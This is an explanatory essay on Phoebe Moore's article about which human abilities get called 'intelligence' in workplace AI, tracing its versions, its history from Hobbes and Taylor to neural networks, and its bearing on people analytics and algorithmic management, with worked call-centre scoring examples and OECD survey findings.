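# Phoebe Moore's "The Mirror for (Artificial) Intelligence": whose intelligence does workplace AI reflect?

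## How the article came about and what it asks, 2018 to 2020

"The Mirror for (Artificial) Intelligence: In Whose Reflection?" is an article by Phoebe V. Moore, a political economist who studies work and technology. It appeared in the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* in an issue dated 2019. Moore asks which human abilities people have in mind when they call a machine intelligent, how those abilities came to stand for intelligence in general, and what follows for workers when employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to hire, direct and judge them. She wrote several versions of the argument between 2018 and 2020 for quite different readers, and the emphasis changed from one version to the next.

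Moore had worked on the measurement of workers for some years before the mirror article. Moore's earlier work includes *The Quantified Self in Precarity: Work, Technology and What Counts* (2018) and Moore, Upchurch and Whittaker's *Humans and Machines at Work*, a collection on monitoring, surveillance and automation. When the mirror article came out, Moore was an associate professor at the University of Leicester's School of Business. By 2026 Moore was at the University of Essex and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Phoebe V. Moore*, also represented workers as a policy expert on AI standards for the European Trade Union Confederation.

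An early form of the argument comes from Moore's fellowship in autumn 2018 at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, a centre for research on digital society. The institute's short profile, *Dr. Phoebe V Moore*, describes work done "from a Marxist perspective" and a view that human intelligence and reason are not fixed categories. That December Moore gave a lecture on the history of work design, whose phases included scientific management, the early twentieth-century method in which managers measure and prescribe each movement of a job, and systems operations research, the use of mathematical models to run large organisations. The institute's announcement of the lecture, *Searching for (Artificial) Intelligence in the History of Work Design* (2018), presents the thesis that each phase had its own idea of what intelligence is, in people and in machines, and that those ideas were linked to productivity.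 It adds that people kept attributing human qualities to machines, especially machines meant to replace or assist workers, while "humans ourselves become mechanized". The announcement places all this within "specific periods of the capitalist mode of production", but the abstracts Moore wrote in 2019 do not mention capitalism.

### Why a labour law journal took up AI

The article appeared in a journal issue guest-edited by Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer then at KU Leuven in Belgium. In *Machines aren't only coming for your job, but for much more*, De Stefano (2019) argued that since Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 working paper on which jobs computers might take over, the debate on the future of work had mostly been about how many jobs would disappear. Hardly anyone asked what the same technology was doing to the jobs that remained. De Stefano's examples included "smart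 badges" that record how fast employees walk, where they go, whom they talk to and how good the conversations are, and software that scans emails and texts for signs of productivity or deviant behaviour. De Stefano granted that new technology can relieve people of monotonous or hazardous tasks, but worried about stress, excessive monitoring and a form of discrimination that is hard to spot because the technology looks objective despite its programmers' biases.

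Two terms recur in everything Moore wrote on the subject. People analytics is the use of data about applicants and workers to compare them, predict their behaviour and guide personnel decisions. Algorithmic management is the wider practice of using software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline work. *Data Laws at Work*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes how employers feed data on workers' speed, movement and behaviour into automated systems, which then allocate tasks, message workers through a chatbot or rate their performance. Some employers also rely on such systems to decide whom to hire, what to pay and whom to dismiss.

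An employer can do all this because the contract of employment gives it authority over the worker, a feature of employment that De Stefano (2018) thought the debate had neglected. He stresses this authority in the abstract of *Negotiating the Algorithm*, a May 2018 draft that treats the management of workers by data as a question of labour law and that became the first article in the issue. Lawyers call the legal power to direct, monitor and discipline workers managerial prerogative. An employer who buys a scoring system therefore gains a new way to exercise a power that the law already grants.

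The contributors met at the end of February 2019 for a workshop at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The ILO's Employment Policy Department and KU Leuven's Institute for Labour Law organised it. De Stefano wanted the issue to bring together economists, lawyers, sociologists and industrial relations specialists, including both academics and ILO officials. That mix explains how an essay on the concept of intelligence could appear alongside articles on privacy regulation and collective bargaining.

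The announcement of March 2019 described Moore's contribution as a paper on how worker surveillance and AI affect occupational safety and health, but the manuscript Moore finished three months later is about what "intelligence" means. No document from the time explains the change. The safety material may have gone into a different paper by Moore, published in 2019, which appears in a reading list on AI and safety at work, ADAPT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The announcement also listed an article by the sociologist Antonio Casilli on the paid and unpaid digital labour that goes into building AI, but Casilli does not appear on the contents page that the Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal put online. Moore's article is the second of the eleven listed there after the introduction, directly after De Stefano's.

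The article's place in the collection makes some sense. De Stefano (2019), in *Introduction*, presents the collection as a case against treating the effects of technology on work as "natural", because they depend on policy choices and would change if those choices did. Moore makes a similar argument about an earlier choice, since someone has already decided what to call intelligent before anyone chooses a policy on intelligent machines.

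### The question and the mirror

Moore (2019) ends the abstract of *The Mirror for (Artificial) Intelligence* by asking "who/what is looking in the mirror at whose/which reflection?" That is, Moore asks which human abilities people attribute to machines when they call them intelligent, who chose those abilities, and who then has to live up to them.

The image of the mirror is easiest to follow in *Capitalism's mirror stage* (Moore, 2020), a short essay that Moore wrote the next spring for *Social Europe*, an online magazine of politics and economics. In Moore's account, people once expected the machine to mirror the human, but now they look into the machine to learn about themselves and one another. A manager, for example, might consult software to learn which applicant has aptitude or which employee is losing interest.

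In an invented example, not one of Moore's, a call centre uses software to count calls, seconds per call and pauses between calls. The software finds patterns in the counts faster than any supervisor could, so people call it intelligent, a word borrowed from human minds. The supervisor then starts to judge the staff by the same counts, and an employee who gets rid of callers quickly looks more able than one who spends twenty minutes calming a frightened caller. The staff must now resemble software that was called intelligent because it resembled one narrow part of human thinking. This can happen without the machine understanding anything, as long as people accept the counts as a fair picture of the person.

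In the *Social Europe* essay, Moore borrows the phrase "mirror stage" from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and describes it as the moment when a child realises that she is separate from her surroundings. Moore argues that workers should have a similar moment with machines and refuse the assumption that the machine will absorb them. This is a hopeful use of Lacan. In Lacan's own account, the infant also takes the image in the mirror for itself, and the image is more whole and more controlled than the infant is, so the sense of self begins with a mistake. That gloomier half arguably suits Moore's subject better, because managers, and in time the workers themselves, may take a workplace score for the person.

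In the abstract, Moore calls the concept of intelligence "relatively un-debated" in AI research. That is hard to defend as a general statement, because philosophers and computer scientists had argued over machine intelligence at least since Alan Turing's 1950 paper. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist after whom the Berlin institute is named, also wrote a well-known book in 1976 against treating human judgement as a kind of computation. A narrower version of Moore's complaint is easier to defend. People in the earlier debate mostly argued about whether machines could have intelligence, and paid much less attention to why employers and engineers valued certain parts of it so highly, or how that affects people at work.

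### Five texts and what changed between them

The accepted manuscript of the journal article is dated June 10, 2019. The University of Leicester's repository shows only the abstract and keeps the file under permanent embargo, in line with the publisher's policy. The article was later printed in volume 41, issue 1.

Bibliographic records date the issue to 2019, but many later writers cite Moore's article as 2020. Perhaps the issue reached readers late, since the next one in the same volume contains an article on the coronavirus and so cannot have gone to press before 2020. The article is best cited as 2019, with the volume and issue number, because "Moore 2020" alone could also mean the *Social Europe* essay or the *Capital & Class* version. *Negotiating the algorithm* (De Stefano, 2019) fills pages 15 to 46, and Moore's article comes next on the contents page, so it should begin on page 47.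 An article by the ILO economist Janine Berg follows, and then *Artificial intelligence is watching you at work* (Aloisi and Gramano, 2019) starts on page 95, so Moore's and Berg's articles must share the 48 pages in between.

In November 2019 the WZB Berlin Social Science Center issued Moore's *The mirror for (artificial) intelligence* as a discussion paper with a slightly different subtitle, "Working in whose reflection?" The economics catalogue IDEAS lists this version as free to download, and the German National Library's copy has 25 leaves. The *Social Europe* essay came out on April 8, 2020. The *Capital & Class* version, *The mirror for (artificial) intelligence in capitalism*, appeared that June (volume 44, issue 2, pages 191 to 200). It builds on a historical article that Moore wrote with Engster for the same special issue.

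The comparison below is based on the abstracts of the academic versions, which can leave out much of what the papers argue.

The manuscript and the Berlin paper both start from the "AI winters", the periods up to the late 1990s when progress and interest in AI fell away, and the new "summer" that followed. For the Berlin paper, Moore dropped the word "failed" before "winters" and cut a mention of the cyberneticists, the mid-century researchers who studied control and feedback in animals and machines. She kept the thesis, which has two parts. The first is that machines help with the "normalization" of what people consider intelligent behaviour, so that one sort of behaviour becomes the standard and people stop noticing that it is only one sort. The second is that machines help with "the integration of autonomous machines into everyday work and life". The two parts support each other. If intelligence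 comes to mean what machines do well, putting a machine in charge of a shift rota seems reasonable.

Both abstracts place this in human resources, robotics and gig work. Machinic intelligence is Moore's term for machine behaviour that people describe as intelligent. According to both abstracts, in these settings it may be assistive, prescriptive, descriptive, collaborative, predictive or affective (related to emotion). Neither abstract mentions capitalism or whose interests the standard serves.

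In the *Social Europe* essay, Moore writes that predictions about workers rely on "specific kinds of intelligences prioritised under capitalism", and gives efficiency, reliability and competitiveness as examples. Two months later, the *Capital & Class* abstract kept the list of six, the closing question and the word "normalisation", but Moore rewrote the second half of the thesis so that machines help to bring "capitalism", rather than "autonomous machines", into everyday work and life.

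That abstract also includes something like a definition. Intelligent behaviour has come to mean the capacity to quantify and measure, and it covers only those aspects of thinking that can solve problems such as obstacles to "the production and extraction of surplus value". Surplus value is Karl Marx's term for the source of profit. Suppose an employee works eight hours, and the first five produce as much value as the day's wage costs the employer. The value produced in the other three hours is the surplus, which goes to the employer. An employer can increase it by lengthening the day, cutting the wage or getting more out of each hour, and the last requires close knowledge of what the employee does in that hour. On this reading, people call machines intelligent for counting, timing and comparing because those abilities help employers extract surplus value.

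Moore already held this view before 2020. The December 2018 lecture referred to the capitalist mode of production, so the 2019 abstracts look like a milder statement of the same position, perhaps written for lawyers and ILO officials. It isn't clear from the journal article's abstract how far the body goes in the Marxist direction.

The two forms of the argument need different evidence. The 2019 form needs only evidence that machines have shaped what people count as intelligent. The *Capital & Class* form also needs evidence that this shaping follows the needs of capital in particular, and an example in Moore's own *Social Europe* essay complicates that claim. The essay opens with control rooms, and the real one it names is Project Cybersyn, built under Chile's socialist president Salvador Allende. Governments with no interest in private profit have also prized calculation and central measurement.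 Moore could answer that the abstract claims only that the favoured ideas of intelligence are "ideologically aligned with capitalism", which does not rule out their appeal to others. But that is a weaker claim than one about surplus value, and the choice between them has practical consequences. If the problem is a narrow standard that everyone has stopped noticing, an employer and a union could agree on a better one. If the standard exists because it helps employers get more out of each hour, they will have a reason to resist any replacement that does not.

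## How the argument traces the idea of intelligence, from Hobbes to neural networks

Frank Engster and Moore give the fullest historical version of Moore's argument in a companion article for *Capital & Class*, *The search for (artificial) intelligence, in capitalism* (2020). They argue that ideas of intelligence from philosophers and social theorists entered the workplace and are "inextricably linked to capitalist production". In *The mirror for (artificial) intelligence in capitalism*, Moore expands on the same episodes and finds a recurring interest in calculation. The episodes run from seventeenth-century philosophy to neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections.

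### Reckoning, tables and the laws of thought

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined reason as "reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting. Two names added together make a statement, and two statements make a syllogism. Hobbes thought that almost anyone who had learned to speak could learn to reason this way, and that people were more equal in mind than in bodily strength. So the idea that thinking is a kind of calculation did not begin as a way of ranking people.

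Ranking began with the division of labour. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithm tables, and he organised the work like the factory Adam Smith had described. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and a large group at the bottom only added and subtracted. The method of differences made this possible. For example, the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 have gaps of 3, 5 and 7, which always grow by 2. Someone who cannot multiply can continue the table by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25.

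The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Difference Engine to do this adding by machine. Pasquinelli (2025) argues in *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture on theories of automation, that computation began as the automation of divided mental labour. Babbage also saw that dividing a job saves money, because the employer no longer has to pay a skilled worker's wage for the easy parts. The engine took over the tasks that de Prony had given to the least trained people. Calculating had low status, and people credited intelligence to whoever decided what to calculate.

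George Boole's *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854) belongs to a different tradition. Boole thought he was describing how human minds reason in general, and he had no interest in who should manage whom. He used letters for classes of things. If *x* is the white things and *y* is the sheep, *xy* is the white sheep. Picking out the white things twice gives the same result as doing it once, so *xx* = *x*. In ordinary algebra only 0 and 1 satisfy that equation, and engineers later built this two-valued logic into circuits.

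### The man who could not understand "percentage"

Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind scientific management, provides the clearest case of crediting managers with intelligence and denying it to workers. Taylor (1911) chose pig-iron handling as an example in *Principles of Scientific Management* because he thought it was about the crudest work people do. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, men picked up 92-pound "pigs" of iron, carried them up a plank and dropped them into a railway car. A gang of about 75 averaged 12½ long tons per man per day, and Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47.

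Taylor started with one man, whom he called Schmidt, and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 if he did exactly as he was told. A supervisor with a watch stood over Schmidt and told him when to lift, walk and rest. By Taylor's account, Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons by half past five, which works out to over 1,100 pigs of iron.

Taylor believed there was a science behind the rest periods. His team had spent years looking for a link between a man's output in foot-pounds, the engineer's measure of mechanical work, and how tired he became, but found none. Then a mathematician, Carl Barth, plotted the data and worked out that the share of the day spent under load mattered instead. A first-class man could carry 92-pound pigs of iron for 43 percent of the day and 46-pound half-pigs for 58 percent. Foot-pounds were the wrong measure because holding a pig still, which involves no mechanical work,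 tires the arms about as much as walking with it.

In Taylor's account, all the intelligence belongs to management. He wrote that the man best suited to the job is "so stupid that the word 'percentage' has no meaning to him", and must therefore learn his pace from someone more intelligent. He extended this to almost all the mechanical trades, and thought that in most cases planning the work and doing it called for two different types of man.

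Taylor's own book makes this hard to believe. Schmidt had saved enough from $1.15 a day to buy a plot of land, and was building a house on it before and after work. The offer only worked because Schmidt could compare two wages. Taylor also admitted that when he was a foreman at Midvale Steel, the combined knowledge and skill of the workers under him was "certainly ten times as great as his own". Under scientific management, managers were to collect such knowledge and reduce it to rules and formulas. By Taylor's own account, much of what he called science began as workers' knowledge. The law of rest periods is an exception, since it came from his team's experiments.

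The real Schmidt was a labourer called Henry Noll. According to ExplorePAHistory's *Henry Noll (1871-1925)*, a local history page, Noll could read and write and served in the volunteer fire department. Taylor's men had set the standard by timing a picked squad that worked at full speed for fourteen minutes. That pace came to 75 tons over a full day, which Taylor cut by 40 percent for rests and delays, without explaining the figure, to get 45. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, checked the primary sources and concluded that the anecdote "was erroneous". If anything, this supports Moore's argument, because Taylor described an energetic and literate man as stupid, apparently to justify leaving the planning to managers.

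Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, engineers of the same period, filmed people at work beside a fast clock and broke each job into fewer than twenty basic elements, which they called "therbligs", roughly their surname spelled backwards. One of them was "plan", so a worker's thinking appeared on the chart as a short interval between two movements. Lillian Gilbreth was trained in psychology and took fatigue and monotony more seriously than Taylor did, but finding the one best way to do the job was still the analyst's role.

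### Conversation, proof and pattern

Alan Turing's idea of intelligence fits the pattern badly. In his 1950 imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing noticed that the machine's speed and accuracy at arithmetic could give it away, so its programmer would have to build in mistakes. Calculation, the ability that Moore thinks the concept of intelligence favours, is therefore a handicap in the game. The judge is looking for ordinary conversation, which nearly every adult can manage. But the game has its own mirror problem, because human judges can easily see their own reflection in the machine and call it intelligent, as a reviewer in the Australian magazine Inside Story points out.

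The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in 1955, when John McCarthy proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, according to a history in Communications of the ACM. McCarthy and the other organisers had a fairly broad idea of intelligence, since they planned to work on language, abstraction and creativity as well as logic. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

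Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a working program to the 1956 workshop, the Logic Theorist, which they had written with J. C. Shaw. It proved theorems in logic by working backwards from the theorem, using rules of thumb to avoid hopeless paths. Twenty years later they generalised the approach into the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that the ability to store, combine and change symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The hypothesis is the boldest statement of symbolic AI, the early approach that treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. A writer recalls in *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate*, published in the London Review of Books, that lecturers in the 1980s still took reasoning to be the most important property of intelligence, although recognising a face involves nothing like a syllogism.

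The link to management is direct in Newell and Simon's work. Simon had studied how administrators make decisions, and both men worked with operations researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. They thought operations research was good at well-defined problems but little help with the vague ones that executives and generals face, and they wanted machines that could help with those. They pictured the intelligent person as an executive, a mathematician or a chess player.

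Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which he described in 1958, learned the humbler skill of recognising simple patterns. It added up the weights of its active inputs and output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. Training raised those weights after a wrong "no" and lowered them after a wrong "yes". Small children and pigeons can recognise shapes too, so this ability is not special to managers. Rule-following and learning from examples were rival ideas of intelligence from the start. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described artificial neurons in 1943, twelve years before McCarthy's proposal, so any account that places neural networks after symbolic AI has the order wrong.

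Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza (1966) comes closest to a pure mirror, because almost all the intelligence was in the people using it. The program searched a typed sentence for keywords and used a template to turn the sentence into a question. A user who typed something about being unhappy might get a question about the unhappiness. Weizenbaum reported that his secretary, who knew he had written the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

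The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, first in a 1965 report for RAND and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that symbolic AI researchers were wrong to assume that skilled people follow rules, perhaps without being aware of them. Someone has to judge when a rule applies. If a second rule decides that, a third must decide when to use the second, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they already have a sense of the situation, which they get from having a body, needs and a life among other people. An experienced nurse, for example, may notice that a patient looks wrong before she can say why.

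This matters to Moore's argument because a lot of manual and caring work depends on that kind of skill, and someone who equates intelligence with explicit reasoning will not see it. Taylor, for example, didn't see it in a man carrying iron up a plank. Dreyfus was less convincing about what programs would be able to do, and in 1967 a chess program beat him. The argument about rules also applies less well to neural networks, since nobody writes down the rules that a network uses.

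### Does calculation serve management?

Calculation appears at most of these steps, but that alone is weak evidence that the concept of intelligence serves management, because mathematicians, astronomers and tax collectors have valued calculation too. Stronger evidence would be examples of people who brought ideas from management into the design of machines, or who preferred one ability to another because managers needed it.

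Babbage passes this test, since the Difference Engine copied de Prony's workforce, and so do Newell and Simon. Pasquinelli adds Turing to those who openly acknowledged the influence of labour management. Turing did compare the computer to a clerk who follows a book of rules, but that seems a weaker influence. Hobbes, Boole, and McCulloch and Pitts do not pass. Taylor fits Moore's account of who gets the credit better than anyone else, but he did not build thinking machines. His planning room does resemble symbolic AI, but the resemblance doesn't show that symbolic AI descended from it.

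Historians have found more links than the few listed here. In *An introduction to the history of AI*, the editors of a 2023 collection write that their contributors stressed management more often than the editors had expected, across several countries and periods. They present AI as an extension of a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s. This is decent evidence, although the editors had chosen themes such as hidden labour in advance, which probably attracted papers of this kind.

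The same collection poses a problem for the Marxist form of the argument. Olessia Kirtchik describes how Soviet researchers from the 1970s treated AI as a way to control complex systems, at a point where controlling machines overlapped with managing society. These researchers were interested in management but had no capitalist class to serve. Ekaterina Babintseva describes how the Soviet psychologist Veniamin Pushkin recorded chess players' eye movements and found that real thinking looked little like Newell and Simon's tidy decision trees. Aaron Mendon-Plasek has found researchers in the early 1950s who wanted learning machines to produce interpretations that might challenge human ones, which Taylor probably would not have wanted. The evidence fits a link between AI and running large organisations, capitalist or not, better than a link between AI and surplus value.

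Engster and Moore could reply that this is the wrong place to look for capitalism. In *The search for (artificial) intelligence, in capitalism*, they argue that an artificial intelligence, which they call a "social machine", has always been at work in machines, humans and money. But if money already counts as artificial intelligence, AI is tied to capitalism almost by definition, and it is hard to see what historical finding could count against the claim.

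Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, makes a version of this argument that is easier to check. In *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), an excerpt from his book *The Eye of the Master*, he argues that people who design machines copy the way workers have already divided up a job. Moore mostly asks which abilities people call intelligent, while Pasquinelli asks where the machine's design comes from. He also discusses neural networks, for which Rosenblatt drew on statistical methods from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Psychologists had used these methods to compare and rank people. In Pasquinelli's view, machine learning automates the measurement of workers.

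The part of the argument about Babbage holds up well. The claim about neural networks is less secure, because a statistical method can come from mental testing without being used for the same purpose. Pasquinelli goes further and says that AI grew out of such measurement "rather than from the quest to solve the 'enigma' of intelligence". But McCulloch and Pitts were working on that enigma. In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli takes a broader view, treating the division of labour as one of several explanations, alongside workers' resistance, measurement and profit.

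### Whether anyone had debated it

Moore's 2019 phrase "relatively un-debated" also does not account for Berman's *Artificial intelligence and the ideology of capitalist reconstruction* (1992), which made much of the same argument. Berman wrote that AI's practical achievements were still modest, but that it had an ideological role like that of scientific management between about 1880 and 1930, and that it extended the routinisation of labour to mental work. Berman also traced AI researchers' conception of human intelligence to their close ties with the US military and large companies. The article appeared in *AI & Society*, a journal on these questions, so Moore's approach was less new than the abstracts suggest.

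However, Cave (2020) noticed the same gap soon after Moore did, observing in *The Problem with Intelligence* that writers on AI had put a lot of effort into defining intelligence and very little into asking how people had used the concept politically. Literature on those political uses did exist, but mostly in work on intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism, so "seldom debated among AI researchers" would have been accurate.

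Cave's history also complicates Moore's, because most of the uses of the idea of intelligence he describes are not about profit. Aristotle defended slavery and the rule of men over women by claiming that people differ in their capacity for reason. European colonisers justified conquest by claiming superior minds. In the First World War, American psychologists, several of them eugenicists, gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits, and one of them used the results to rank races. So Taylor was writing at a time when ranking people by intelligence was becoming respectable science, and employers were among several groups who found the ranking useful. Cave adds that this history does not show that the science of measuring intelligence is wrong.

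### After the Riemann proof

Moore writes that people "ascribe" or "attribute" intelligence to machines. In 2019 a reader could take this to mean that the machines had little intelligence of their own, but that reading is no longer tenable. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The next day the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Machine intelligence is hard to dismiss as a projection when a Lean check doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the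 machine, whereas Eliza's effect depended on what the user read into the program.

A defender of Moore can answer that the argument was about which abilities people value and who gets to choose them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of artificial general intelligence, supports this answer. It treats the values in different accounts of such intelligence as choices on which people can legitimately disagree. Even a great mathematical proof cannot settle whether skill at mathematics should count for more than skill at calming a frightened patient.

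This answer works for the 2019 form of the argument, but the *Capital & Class* form has a further problem because it ties the favoured abilities to measurement and to the extraction of surplus value. Proving a theorem is not measurement, and mathematicians wanted this proof for more than 160 years without any employer needing it. An AI company may well profit from the problem's prestige, but that does not explain why the problem became prestigious.

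The proof also doesn't show that everything sold as AI works. Bender (2026) argues that people mistake separate systems, built for purposes such as chess, translation or protein folding, for one flexible intelligence. That describes Claude poorly, since it is a general-purpose model, but it is a fair warning about software that scores job applicants. Lean can check a proof line by line, but an employer who buys a score for "enthusiasm" has no comparable way to find out whether it is right.

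## What workplace AI reflected around 2020

Most of the software Moore had in mind is far simpler than a program that proves theorems. In the abstract of each academic version, Moore lists the same six behaviours of workplace AI but doesn't say which tool shows which behaviour. Moore gives concrete examples in more practical writing, especially *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a BBVA OpenMind chapter partly adapted from a 2019 paper for the European Union's workplace safety agency.

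All the tools in this table are Moore's examples. Moore also supplies the first three labels, while the last three pairings are interpretation.

| Behaviour | Tool | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Cami, a chatbot at the retailer Dixons Carphone | Answers customers' simpler questions |
| Collaborative | "Cobots", robots that work beside people in factories and warehouses | Take over some tasks within a job |
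| Predictive | People analytics software | Estimates which employees are likely to leave |
| Prescriptive | A headset or tablet on a production line | Shows a worker how to do an unfamiliar task |
| Descriptive | A worker's profile on a gig platform such as Uber | Sums up customer ratings and jobs accepted |
| Affective | Sentiment analysis in a call centre | Estimates moods from words in emails and calls |

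A single tool can show several of the six behaviours. Moore (2020), in *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work*, a study for the European Parliament, writes that people attribute five of them, all but "descriptive", to people analytics. One behaviour can also turn into another. An Uber profile starts as a description of a driver, but the company can use low ratings to shut the driver out of the app, and drivers who know this will treat the rating as an instruction.

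The headset is the closest of these tools to scientific management. Some factories now make small custom orders instead of one product in bulk, so a worker learns a task from the headset's screen, does it until the order is complete and then gets a different one. Despite the apparent variety, Moore warns in BBVA OpenMind that these workers build up no lasting skill, and that only the people who design the instructions need any. Moore also reports that Amazon's cobots cut the training of new workers to less than two days. Shorter training is convenient for new workers but makes every worker easier to replace.

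Moore also gives examples of benefits. At one optical parts company, an employee used to sit still for hours, checking pictures of tiny chips for faults. Software took over the whole task, which ended the eye strain and muscle problems that came with it.

### From data to a picture of the worker

In the *Social Europe* essay, Moore concentrates on people analytics. An employer collects data about applicants or staff. Software looks for patterns and compares people across data sets, then predicts, for example, each person's aptitude for a job or likelihood of losing interest in it. The prediction then shapes how the manager sees the person. Moore describes this as asking machines to "relay truths, or subjective images about other people".

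In that last step, the manager sees the employee as the software describes her, and that description can also change her. If the software marks her as likely to leave, for instance, her manager may stop giving her interesting work, which gives her a reason to leave.

Moore offers Lacan as a way out, but workers would seem to gain little just from realising that they are separate from the machine. An employee can know that she is more than her score and still lose her job because of it. Moore seems to see this difficulty, because the essay goes on to imagine workers taking over the "control rooms" and deciding which tools the workplace uses. That would give them power over the mirror as well as a better understanding of it.

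The "intelligences" that Moore says capitalism prioritises (efficiency, reliability and competitiveness) are odd examples of intelligence. A dishwasher can be efficient and reliable, and competitiveness is an attitude towards other people. All three are better described as qualities an employer wants in whoever or whatever does the work. An employer can use software to get them, as in a case Moore recounts in the European Parliament study. Levy (2015) studied a trucking company that shared data on drivers' performance among their colleagues so that they would compete. Manuals for tracking technology often advised employers to appeal to competitiveness to overcome resistance to the technology. So the company was using the software to make drivers more competitive rather than to find out how competitive they already were.

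Moore expects people analytics to cause stress when employers use it carelessly in appraisals. Workers may feel spied on, and they may overwork if they think employers could use the data to decide who gets laid off. Moore presents these as likely effects in the *Social Europe* essay but doesn't measure them. In the research she cites in the parliamentary study, monitoring raises productivity in some cases and lowers it in others. It can also increase absences and make staff less trusting.

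### Two call-centre workers

An employer's choice of measure can determine which worker looks better. In an invented example, two call-centre workers, A and B, both have full attendance and a target of 50 calls a day. A takes 60 calls and solves half of the callers' problems at the first attempt, while B takes 45 and solves 90 percent.

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls divided by target | 1.2 | 0.9 |
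| Share of problems solved at the first call | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Attendance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First score: 0.8 × calls + 0.2 × attendance | **1.16** | **0.92** |
| Second score: 0.4 × calls + 0.4 × problems solved + 0.2 × attendance | **0.88** | **0.92** |

A scores higher under the first formula and B under the second, although neither has done anything differently. Attendance adds 0.2 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the order. If the employer keeps it at 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 between calls and problems solved, the two workers tie when calls get a weight of about 0.46, and A scores higher than B only if the weight is larger. The employer can't work out the right weight from data about the two workers, because it depends on what the call centre is for.

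The second formula is arguably closer to what callers want. B solves about 40 problems a day on the first call, compared with A's 30. If everyone whose problem A failed to solve rings back once, the centre gets 30 more calls, and any that A answers will raise A's score. But the second formula isn't neutral either, since B might be getting the easier callers.

Suppose the employer then uses the first scores to train software that picks recruits. The software will look for applicants who resemble A and may become very good at finding them. A test of its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the test would compare the predictions with the same scores.

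All of this would still be true if the employer worked out the scores on a pocket calculator and nobody mentioned intelligence. So it's fair to ask what Moore's critique of the word "intelligence" adds to the ordinary advice to choose objectives carefully.

Moore argues in BBVA OpenMind that people increasingly treat machines as decision-makers because they project intelligence onto them, and asks whether this will make management less accountable. If B's supervisor uses a written formula, B can ask why it gives no credit for solving problems. But if the supervisor says that the AI rated A higher, B may not know what to dispute, and the supervisor may not know either.

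The word may also affect which abilities people notice. If intelligence means getting through calls quickly, B's patience looks like a pleasant personality trait, which employers don't usually pay much extra for. Moore similarly asks in the parliamentary study what people analytics leaves uncounted. Her examples include preparation, emotional labour and domestic work, which women and marginalised groups often do without pay or much acknowledgement.

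Both answers are plausible, but they are claims about how people react to a word, and an example with two imaginary workers can't confirm them. To test the first, researchers could show managers identical scores, tell half that the scores came from an AI and half that they came from a formula, and count how often each group overruled the score. The result isn't obvious, since some managers might trust the AI less. In the example, changing the weights would help B much more than changing the name.

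### What managers say about the software

Moore's argument is conceptual, so evidence about how common such software is and what it does must come from elsewhere. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) presents an employer survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD's summary of the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, describes it as the first representative multi-country survey of firms on the subject.

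The managers reported whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, such as tools for drawing up schedules, tracking work speed, checking the tone of phone calls and keeping a performance leaderboard. In the United States, 90 percent said their firm had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more. Far more European firms used the software to instruct (69 percent) or monitor (67 percent) workers than to evaluate them (35 percent).

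These figures are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include software that collects data about workers without processing it, and many of the tools don't use AI. The survey is therefore better evidence that managers rely on software to measure work than that they rely on anything people would call intelligent.

Sixty percent of managers said that the tools improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes to more information, greater speed and more autonomy in deciding. Managers also tended to report higher job satisfaction. They thought the tools had given them more freedom to decide, which counts somewhat against one of the fears in the *Social Europe* essay, that machines might remove the role of the human manager.

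Even so, nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools saw at least one problem with them. The most common, at 28 percent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Managers also mentioned decisions whose logic they couldn't follow and poor protection of workers' health, at 27 percent each. Moore had raised all three worries by 2020. She was probably right about the problem, but the survey asked about "software" and managers still found accountability unclear, so the word "intelligence" may have less to do with it than she thought.

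The survey's main weakness for this purpose is that only managers answered it. Managers are well placed to say whether a leaderboard makes decisions easier, but not what it's like for a worker ranked at the bottom. They disagreed about how the tools affected bias. Those in the United States commonly thought the tools reduced it, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

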